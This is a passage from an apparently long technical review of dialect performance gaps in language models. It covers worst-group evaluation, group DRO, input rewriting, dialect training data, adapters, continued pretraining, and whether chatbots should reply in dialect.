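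That favours more data over more parameters, but the type of data matters too. Mizumoto and colleagues found that adding a corpus of Japanese dialects to the training data usually improved the ratio of dialect scores to standard Japanese scores. Part of that change came from the BLEU score for standard Japanese, which rose or fell by up to about 0.02. More text of the usual kind is a weaker remedy. In the Arabic models that Altakrori and colleagues tested, accuracy rose far more than the gap between Modern Standard Arabic and dialect shrank.

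Evidence on instruction tuning is the thinnest, because these studies don't compare the gaps between groups in the same model before and after tuning. Later training can still leave a model weak on some groups. *Group Distributionally Robust Optimization-Driven Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning* (2026) divided maths problems into groups and rewarded a model for correct answers. After standard training, the model solved 33.9% of the worst group's problems at the first attempt, compared with 39.6% after training with a version of group DRO. The researchers describe this as a toy study, and its groups were not dialects. Mire and colleagues' tests of reward models suggest that training on preferences could even widen a dialect gap.

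Compressing a trained model to make it cheaper to run can also affect groups unequally. *The Asymmetric Harms of LLM Compression* (2026) reports that a small change in the overall score can hide gains for one subgroup and losses for another.

### Does average accuracy predict accuracy under shift?

Miller and colleagues found in 2021 that, across many different models, those with higher accuracy on familiar data also tended to have higher accuracy on shifted data. The relationship was nearly linear, and they called it "accuracy on the line". The Arabic exam results fit this pattern, since the five models compared earlier rank in the same order on MSA and on the dialects. Choosing the best model on the standard variety is therefore a reasonable start.

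*DeconDTN-Toolkit* (2026) studied data from several sources in which the link between source and label changes between training and use. Across five training runs, worst-group accuracy before the change did not strongly correlate with worst-group accuracy after it. This is a small test of one set-up, but it shows that a good worst-group score can fail to carry over to the changed data.

A model that does well on one kind of new data can still fail on another. In *Do Generalisation Results Generalise?* (2025), Boglioni, Sgobbi and colleagues fine-tuned two families of open models to judge whether one sentence follows from another, then tested them on seven other datasets. A 30-billion-parameter model scored 96.1% on the kind of data it had trained on, 86.0% on one new dataset and 49.7% on another, where guessing would score 50%.

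The researchers then removed the part of each score that performance on familiar data could explain. For each checkpoint $t$ in a training run and each new dataset $d$, they computed the residual

$$e_t^{d} = s_t^{d} - f^{d}\bigl(s_t^{\text{familiar}}\bigr)$$

where $s$ is accuracy and $f^d$ is the accuracy on $d$ that one would expect from the familiar score. If a model were robust in general, the residuals for different datasets would rise and fall together. Some pairs of datasets did so for one model and moved in opposite directions for another, with no trend by size. The models are older and smaller than current ones, and the study covers only one task. Still, a model that copes well with misspellings or an unfamiliar topic may not cope with dialect, which agrees with what Lin and colleagues found when they compared AAE with typing errors.

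High accuracy on one kind of input is also a poor predictor of how much accuracy will drop on another. In *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors* (2025), researchers altered the inputs of tasks that a language model did with 96 to 98% accuracy. Longer inputs lowered accuracy by one point, added typos lowered it from 96 to 80%, and rewording a template lowered it from 98 to 71%.

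Researchers have designed methods to predict a model's accuracy under other kinds of distribution shift without labelled examples, which would be useful for dialect text. *ODP-Bench* (2025) found that these methods fail on subgroups where a misleading clue correlates strongly with the label, though they work much better on ordinary image categories. The toxicity data from which classifiers learned to associate African American English (AAE) with abuse resemble the case where the methods fail.

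### How reliable is a worst-group score?

Reporting the worst group's score as well as the average exposes hidden failures, but the lowest of many scores is partly due to chance. Suppose a model is right 80% of the time in each of 50 dialects, and a test has 100 questions per dialect. Each score has a standard error of 4 points. The lowest of the 50 scores will on average be about 9 points too low, so the model will appear to be only about 71% accurate in one dialect even though it is equally accurate in all of them.

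Marchenko and Somov (2026), in *Inflated, Deflated, Model-Specific*, used software that rewrites prompts and keeps the best one, and tested the results with Gemma 3 12B. On CivilComments, the best of 36 prompts raised the worst group's score by 1.9 points. Random resampling showed that the best prompt would gain 2.7 points on average even if none of the 36 were better than the original, so the measured gain could be due to chance.

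A worst-group score can also hide a real gain. In toxicity detection across six languages, one prompt raised the score for Amharic, the lowest-scoring language, by 6.1 points. German's score fell slightly and became the lowest, so the worst-group score rose by only 2.4 points. Marchenko and Somov therefore recommend also tracking the group that was worst at the start.

The number of groups also matters. When the researchers divided the same MultiNLI examples into ten random groups, the number of prompts with a statistically significant gain fell from 17 to none. The four significant gains for initially weak groups did not appear on GPT-4o mini or a large Qwen model, and some became losses. An improvement for one model's worst dialect may therefore not carry over to another model.

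### Where the theory fits dialects, and where it doesn't

WILDS describes a model's training data as a mixture of groups, $P^{\text{train}} = \sum_d q_d^{\text{train}} P_d$, and the data it is used on as a different mixture of the same groups. This fits dialects well when a corpus contains all of them, but not in the proportions found in use. *Different Perturbations, Different Mechanisms* (2026) confirms that losses differ between groups. In its German, Italian and Arabic tests, pretrained models generally needed more bits per character for dialect text than for the standard version. Dividing the loss by characters helps because dialect text can contain more tokens, which makes averages per token hard to compare. A dialect that makes up a tiny fraction of the corpus, or is absent from it, is closer to a domain generalisation problem, where group DRO has a poor record.

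The theory also assumes that each example's group is known. Sagawa and colleagues' method needs a group label for every training example, though not once the model is in use. Other methods need fewer labels, and sometimes none. *ProME* (2026), for example, trains without group labels but uses them in a validation set to choose the final model. Web text rarely has dialect labels, and automatic ones can be badly wrong, as checks of supposed AAE texts in C4 showed. A method that identifies dialect only by its high loss will also pick out garbled text and lists of search terms.

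Dialects also don't divide into natural groups. They shade into one another, writers mix them, and a label such as "Egyptian" covers both Cairene and Sa'idi Arabic. An average over a group that broad can still hide poor performance on Sa'idi. Narrower groups have fewer examples each, which makes the worst group's score noisier.

Words that change meaning between dialects are the hardest case. Theoretical work on shift often assumes only covariate shift, as *Contextures* (2025) does. That assumption holds for Sagawa and colleagues' images, where a water bird on land is still a water bird, so one model can be right about every group. It fails for the Arabic form *nktb*, which means different things in Cairo and Tunis. Group DRO still formally applies to such a word, since each dialect's usage stays constant, but without context it can only produce a compromise like the 0.5 in the worked example.

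## What reduces the loss on dialect text, and at what cost?

Developers can rewrite dialect text before giving it to a model, train the model on dialect versions of a task, add a small trained component, or continue the model's pretraining on dialect text. Rewriting the text leaves the model unchanged, while continued pretraining can change every parameter.

### Rewriting the input

The Vietnamese dialect sentence *Gấy tau nỏ biết mi mô* means "My wife doesn't know you." Gemini 2.5 Flash translated it into English as "I don't know where you are", and Claude Sonnet 4 translated it as "I don't know what you're saying." Both models translated the sentence correctly when given the standard Vietnamese version.

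The example comes from *ViDia2Std* (Ta, Dinh and Nguyen, 2026), which presents a corpus for training a program to do this rewriting. The researchers collected Facebook comments from all 63 provinces that Vietnam then had. Nine native speakers corrected the typing errors in each comment, kept the dialect, and then wrote a standard version. This produced 13,657 sentence pairs, about two thirds of them from central Vietnam. The annotators earned about 4 US cents per pair, or roughly $520 in total.

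The team used 10,870 pairs to fine-tune five existing models to predict each word of the standard sentence from the dialect sentence and the words already written. The best, mBART-large-50, had a word error rate of about 12% on new sentences. The paper doesn't report the error rate for leaving the dialect sentences unchanged. In one of the corpus's sample pairs, five of the nine words are the same in both versions.

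The effect on later tasks is more informative. The team had six systems translate 600 dialect sentences into English, with and without the rewriting step, and Gemini 2.5 Flash accepted or rejected each translation. The last two columns count the sentences whose verdict changed after rewriting.

| System | Accepted, original dialect | Accepted, after rewriting | Newly accepted | Newly rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
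| Microsoft Azure | 11.3% | 22.3% | 88 | 22 |
| Google Cloud | 38.3% | 45.8% | 88 | 43 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 47.0% | 57.0% | 102 | 42 |
| Kimi K2 | 51.3% | 64.2% | 125 | 48 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 54.5% | 63.2% | 102 | 50 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 61.8% | 67.0% | 78 | 47 |

Rewriting improved every system, but the one that handled dialect best gained least and had the worst ratio of new successes to new failures. The team didn't have the systems translate the human-written standard sentences, so it is unclear how much of the dialect gap the rewriting closed.

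Ta and colleagues examined all 252 new failures by hand. They attributed 44 to the rewriting program, 118 to the translation system mishandling a correct standard sentence, and 90 to the judge giving different verdicts to equivalent translations. They take this as evidence that their rewriting is reliable. But when the extra step leads to a worse translation, the user is worse off whichever component caused it. The count also leaves out sentences that the rewriting program garbled but the translation system would have got wrong anyway. The judge's inconsistency probably produced some false successes too, which nobody checked.

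Rewriting also helped a Vietnamese sentiment classifier. Its accuracy on 1,603 dialect sentences, labelled by two language models rather than by people, rose from 50.6% to 62.1%. Rewriting corrected 265 errors and introduced 80. The classifier had been calling far too many dialect sentences positive, and most of the improvement came from negative sentences that it now recognised. On positive sentences, rewriting introduced 28 errors and corrected only 12.

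Rewriting dialect text can remove part of its message. Ta and colleagues found that their models sometimes replaced specialised terms with everyday ones or dropped signs of tone and style. A program that changed "all right, duck?" to "hello" would lose the affection in the greeting.

The test sentences were all in dialect, so they don't show how much rewriting harms standard text. That harm could matter in practice, since having GPT-5 rewrite every image prompt in the DialectGen tests slightly lowered scores on ordinary captions. The Vietnamese results also don't show how much rewriting would help a chatbot answer questions. Tran and colleagues did not try it on their benchmark, and GPT-4o lost only about a point there, so rewriting could recover little.

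### Training on dialect versions of a task

Developers who can train the model can have it learn from the dialect directly. In *VALUE*, Ziems, Chen and colleagues (2022) tested this with RoBERTa, a relative of BERT with about 125 million parameters. They converted the training sets of seven language tasks into African American English (AAE), using rules they wrote for 11 grammatical features and a dictionary of nearly 2,000 word pairs, such as "friend" and "homie". They kept the original labels and trained the model on the standard version, the AAE version or both.

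The table gives accuracy on three of the tasks: judging whether one sentence follows from another (MNLI), judging whether a sentence answers a question (QNLI), and labelling film reviews as positive or negative (SST-2). The last column uses rule-made sentences that AAE speakers in Atlanta approved and sentences they wrote themselves.

| Task | Training text | Standard test | Rule-made AAE test | AAE test checked by speakers |
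|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI | standard | 83.6 | 82.8 | 82.1 |
| | AAE | 83.1 | 83.5 | 82.9 |
| | both | 83.8 | 83.6 | 83.3 |
| QNLI | standard | 92.8 | 91.4 | 91.2 |
| | AAE | 92.5 | 91.8 | 91.8 |
| | both | 92.8 | 92.3 | 92.0 |
| SST-2 | standard | 94.6 | 92.4 | 92.0 |
| | AAE | 94.0 | 93.0 | 92.8 |
| | both | 94.8 | 93.9 | 93.2 |

Training on both versions usually worked best, and it never lowered the standard score by more than 0.2 points on any of the seven tasks. One would expect this under covariate shift, because both versions of a sentence have the same label, so fitting one dialect doesn't conflict with fitting the other. Training on AAE alone lowered the standard score by up to 0.6 points.

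The gains are about one point, and they partly reflect learning the rules themselves, because the rules generated between two thirds and four fifths of the speaker-checked sentences in these three tasks, which speakers then approved. The rules also sometimes produce errors. One drops the possessive ending, which is grammatical in "Rolanda bed" but wrong in a brand name such as "Reese's Pieces". Ziems and colleagues used as many dialect features as they could to make the test hard, so the training text contains them more densely than most people's writing does.

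The larger practical problem is that the method must be repeated for each task. A company that sorts complaints, answers questions and summarises letters needs three dialect training sets and three rounds of training.

### Adapters that work for any task

An adapter is a small network that developers insert between the layers of an already trained model and train while keeping the model's parameters frozen. *TADA* (Held, Ziems and Yang, 2023) used one to make the model's internal representations of dialect input resemble those of standard English input, so that whatever the model had learned to do with standard English would also work on dialect.

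They took 1,000 standard sentences and converted them into a dialect with Multi-VALUE. The frozen model turns each standard sentence into a vector $c_{\text{std}}$, and the model with the adapter turns the dialect version into $c_{\text{dial}}$. Training reduces the distance between them:

$$L_{\text{seq}} = \lVert c_{\text{std}} - c_{\text{dial}} \rVert_2$$

A second loss applies to individual tokens. A separate network learns to tell the dialect representations from the standard ones, and the adapter learns to produce representations that this network can't tell apart. Nearly all the benefit comes from the first loss. Removing the second lowered the average score on AAE by only 0.3 points, while removing the first caused training to collapse.

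Developers then combine the dialect adapter with an ordinary adapter trained on the task in standard English. Held and colleagues did this with RoBERTa on the same seven tasks, and the model averaged 83.5 on the standard English versions. The last column leaves out CoLA, the task of judging whether a sentence is grammatical, because it dominates the results.

| Dialect | Without dialect adapter | With dialect adapter | Gain | Gain without CoLA |
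|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAE | 74.7 | 77.5 | 2.8 | 0.8 |
| Indian English | 74.4 | 74.7 | 0.3 | 0.6 |
| Nigerian English | 76.3 | 76.7 | 0.4 | −0.1 |
| Singaporean English | 70.9 | 74.8 | 3.9 | 1.2 |

The adapter removed about a third of the loss on AAE. Adapters trained on AAE versions of each task reached 80.8, so the general adapter achieved less than half of their gain. But it took only about half an hour to train on one graphics card, and it has 895,000 parameters, less than 1% of the model's, however many tasks it is used for.

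Switching the adapter off for standard input avoids any loss in performance there, but this requires identifying the variety of each message. The tests used only dialect text generated by rules, which has few of the changes in topic and tone found in real dialect writing. They also covered only models that classify text and no models that generate it.

Later work tried to avoid training a new adapter for each dialect. Much of it uses low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which adds a small correction to a matrix $W$ of the model's parameters:

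$$W' = W + \frac{\alpha}{r}\,BA$$

$B$ and $A$ are narrow matrices that share a small dimension $r$, and $\alpha$ scales the correction. If $W$ has 4,096 rows and columns, it contains 16.8 million numbers, and a correction with $r = 16$ needs only 131,072.

*Task-Agnostic Low-Rank Adapters for Unseen English Dialects* (2023) describes a network that generates such corrections from a list of a dialect's grammatical features. Since dialects share many features, it can produce an adapter for a dialect absent from its training data. *DADA* (2023) instead trains nearly 200 adapters, one per feature, and combines them to suit the text. This improved results in five English dialects and also helped FLAN-T5, a model that follows written instructions.

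Methods like these need a good description of the dialect. Researchers usually take it from the Electronic World Atlas of Varieties of English (eWAVE), which covers grammar but not spelling or vocabulary. An adapter built from eWAVE may handle "he be driving" and still fail on a dialect word such as "mardy".

### Continuing the pretraining

Rules aren't necessary if there is enough real text. In continued pretraining, a developer resumes the model's pretraining on a corpus of the dialect.

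In *Low-Resource Dialect Adaptation of Large Language Models*, Khan, Saidani and colleagues (2025) did this for Québec French with 86.6 million tokens, a very small corpus for the purpose. About 60% was formal text, such as books and Wikipedia articles, and the rest came mostly from forums and online comments. They used LoRA, so training changed less than 1% of the parameters. They then tested three models on four tasks in Québec French and four in general French. They scored each task by macro-F1, the average of the F1 scores for the possible answers. The table shows the change in score after six passes through the corpus.

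| Model | Québec French | General French |
|---|---|---|
| CroissantLLM, 1.35 billion parameters | +4.5 | +3.5 |
| Llama 3.2, 1 billion | +1.2 | −8.0 |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion | +1.7 | +13.0 |

Khan and colleagues conclude that the method works if the model is large enough to learn from the new text without losing what it had already learned. The scores give little support for this. On the task of judging whether a Québec French sentence is grammatical, a program that always answered "yes" would score 41.0, because 69.5% of the sentences are grammatical. The 8-billion-parameter Llama scored 41.0 before training and 41.7 after. When choosing the correct sentence of a pair, it scored 32.4 both times, the same as if it had always picked the same option. When matching expressions to one of ten definitions, its score rose from 5.8 to 8.9, still below the roughly 10 expected from guessing.

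The large gain in general French has a similar weakness. The model's score on film reviews rose from 34.4 to 57.1, but it started near 34.2, the score for always giving the more common answer. The gain may therefore come more from varying its answers than from learning French. All three models also scored 2 to 19 points lower on yes/no questions about a passage, possibly because the new corpus contained no such questions.

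*DiaLLM* is a broader test, covering three model families and every later stage of training. The researchers first updated all the models' parameters on about 20 million tokens from 18 varieties in the International Corpus of English, which collects speech and writing from many countries. They then applied instruction tuning, which teaches a model to answer requests. One branch used example answers in standard English. The other used answers that Multi-VALUE had converted into Australian, Indian or Northern British English, with each model specialising in one variety.

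The table shows the results for the standard branch. GLUE is the standard English original of VALUE, and the sentiment test covers British, Indian and Australian English.

| Model | Test | Original model | After continued pretraining | After instruction tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 8B | GLUE | 68.4 | 59.1 | 64.0 |
| | VALUE (AAE) | 56.1 | 50.3 | 65.6 |
| | Sentiment | 86.1 | 89.9 | 90.2 |
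| Llama 3.1 8B | GLUE | 52.9 | 46.6 | 49.3 |
| | VALUE (AAE) | 43.2 | 38.8 | 43.8 |
| | Sentiment | 87.1 | 87.3 | 84.7 |
| Gemma 3 4B | GLUE | 62.8 | 50.6 | 50.8 |
| | VALUE (AAE) | 52.8 | 42.3 | 43.7 |
| | Sentiment | 85.2 | 82.2 | 82.5 |

Only Qwen clearly improved on AAE, by 9.5 points, and the gap between its standard English and AAE scores disappeared. Llama's AAE score barely changed, and Gemma's fell by 9 points. All three models lost 3.6 to 12 points on standard English. No comparison model had the same instruction tuning without the dialect corpus, so even Qwen's gain may not come from the dialect text. AAE is also not one of the three varieties the project set out to serve.

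### Getting a model to write dialect

These models' answers contained almost no dialect features, even after continued pretraining on dialect text or instruction tuning on standard answers. Changing this required training the models on dialect answers.

They also compared three ways of pushing further. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) gives the model pairs of answers and trains it to favour one, here the dialect version over the standard original. The other two methods, GRPO and GSPO, have the model write four answers to each prompt, score them with a formula and make the better ones more probable. The formula was

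$$R = 0.8\,\phi_{\text{dialect}} + 0.1\,\phi_{\text{meaning}} + 0.1\,\phi_{\text{similarity}}$$

The first term rises with the number of dialect features an automatic classifier detects, and the other two check that the answer still means the same as a reference answer.

Two people per variety then read the Llama model's answers to 25 casual questions and chose the more dialectal answer in each pair. The table gives the percentage of choices, excluding ties, that went to the first-named version.

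| Comparison | Australian | Indian | Northern British |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tuned on dialect answers, against tuned on standard answers | 48% | 84% | 87% |
| GRPO aimed at one variety, against GRPO aimed at all | 34% | 71% | 85% |
| GRPO aimed at one variety, against tuning on dialect answers alone | 46% | 55% | 38% |

Tuning on dialect answers worked for Indian and Northern British English but not for Australian English, where the two readers also agreed little better than chance. GRPO produced the answers with the most dialect features in all three model families, but it added nothing that people could reliably notice. Readers choosing among the three methods gave about half their votes for Indian and Northern British English to DPO, which produced the fewest dialect features.

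This is probably because the formula rewards dialect features but not the way people combine them. One GRPO model trained for Northern British English wrote about decisions that "align with me core values", which mixes a dialect pronoun with corporate language. Automatic judges aren't a safe substitute for speakers either. In the second comparison, the language model Phi-4 chose the targeted GRPO answers every time, including the Australian ones that people mostly rejected.

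*Saudi-Dialect-ALLaM* (2025) describes LoRA tuning of a 7-billion-parameter Arabic model to write Saudi dialect. One version uses a tag that names the dialect, and the other doesn't. The tag lets the developer or user choose the variety, so the model doesn't have to infer it.

### Should a model answer in dialect at all?

The readers in these tests chose the more dialectal answer, which is not necessarily the one they would want from a chatbot. *DialectLLM*, first titled MDial, argues that the two differ. For the paper, linguists and native speakers rated how common each grammatical feature in eWAVE is in their country and judged whether a model should use it in its own replies. They said no to up to 90% of the features, depending on the dialect. For example, they all agreed that people often use "like" as a filler but that a model should not.

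The 90% is a maximum, and it is a share of the atlas's list, which includes some rare or old-fashioned features, not of everyday grammar. An Irish rewrite based on the atlas contained "thou", which Irish annotators rejected as archaic. The annotators' ratings of how people speak matched the atlas only 34% of the time, which is a problem for every repair that relies on the atlas, including the adapters and the reward in *DiaLLM*.

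The researchers then made two dialect versions of chatbot replies. One included all the features the annotators had found in people's speech, and the other included only those they had approved for a model to use. Native speakers of six varieties preferred the restrained version in 80.65% of pairs and the full version in 4.23%. Irish speakers chose the restrained version 99% of the time, while Indian speakers chose it 53% of the time and had no preference in another 41%.

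This is good evidence against replies stuffed with dialect grammar, but not for replies in American English, which the speakers were not offered. The restrained replies still used local words and spellings and some local grammar. The instructions may also have influenced the result. The form for rating features stressed that models should respond "in a grammatically correct manner", and in a related comparison the speakers read that users may use double negatives but that the model "generally should not". For some varieties, including Australian and Canadian English, a single linguist rated the grammar.

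The opposing view is that a chatbot which understands a dialect but always answers in the standard treats the dialect as something to put up with. *DiaLLM* makes this argument, though it claims only that speakers "should have the option" of a reply in their own variety. Khan and colleagues worry that tools correcting dialect to the prestige form, such as grammar checkers and autocomplete, teach users that their way of writing is a mistake. The user is the author in those tools, so the argument against a chatbot writing in dialect doesn't apply. For example, autocomplete should be able to suggest "mardy" to someone in Derby writing to a friend.

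It seems reasonable to let the user choose the variety and, if they don't, to have the model keep to the local vocabulary and spelling that speakers approved of. Guessing is risky because even the best models in *DialectLLM*'s tests identified the variety of a conversation only about 70% of the time. Claude Opus 4.1 recognised Canadian English in 33% of cases and called it American in 31%. Fine-tuning can improve this. Training on the project's artificial conversations raised Qwen 3 8B's accuracy from 38.9% to 58.3% on real text from six countries. But training only on naming the dialect made the model worse at picking a suitable reply, by 10.6 points on average.

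### Choosing a repair

The possible fixes depend first on what the developer can change. A council that rents a chatbot through another company's service can usually change only the input text and the accompanying instructions.

| Repair | Access needed | Dialect material in the studies |
|---|---|---|
| Rewriting the input | none to the model itself | 10,870 sentence pairs for training |
| Training on dialect versions of a task | ability to fine-tune | the task's training set, rewritten by rule |
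| Dialect adapter | the model's parameters | 1,000 sentence pairs, made by rule |
| Continued pretraining | the model's parameters | 20 to 87 million tokens |

Rewriting suits a weak or fixed system that only has to interpret text, such as an old sentiment classifier or a translation service. It makes less sense with a strong language model, because the gains are smaller and the rewriter's mistakes can still hurt the results. For a single important task where fine-tuning is allowed, training on a mix of standard and dialect examples is the better choice, because it gave the largest gains in the adapter tests and reduced performance on the standard variety almost not at all in Ziems and colleagues' experiment. An adapter is better when there are many tasks and only a thousand or so sentence pairs, preferably written by dialect speakers.

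Continued pretraining needs millions of words of real dialect text and a check on standard tasks afterwards, since all three *DiaLLM* models got worse at them. With enough text that resembles what people write, a model can also be trained for one dialect from the start, as DziriBERT was for Algerian, though it will be weaker on other varieties. For a dialect with almost no text, the only methods here that need no examples build an adapter from a description of the dialect's grammar. They would still need a word list from its speakers, because the atlas has none.
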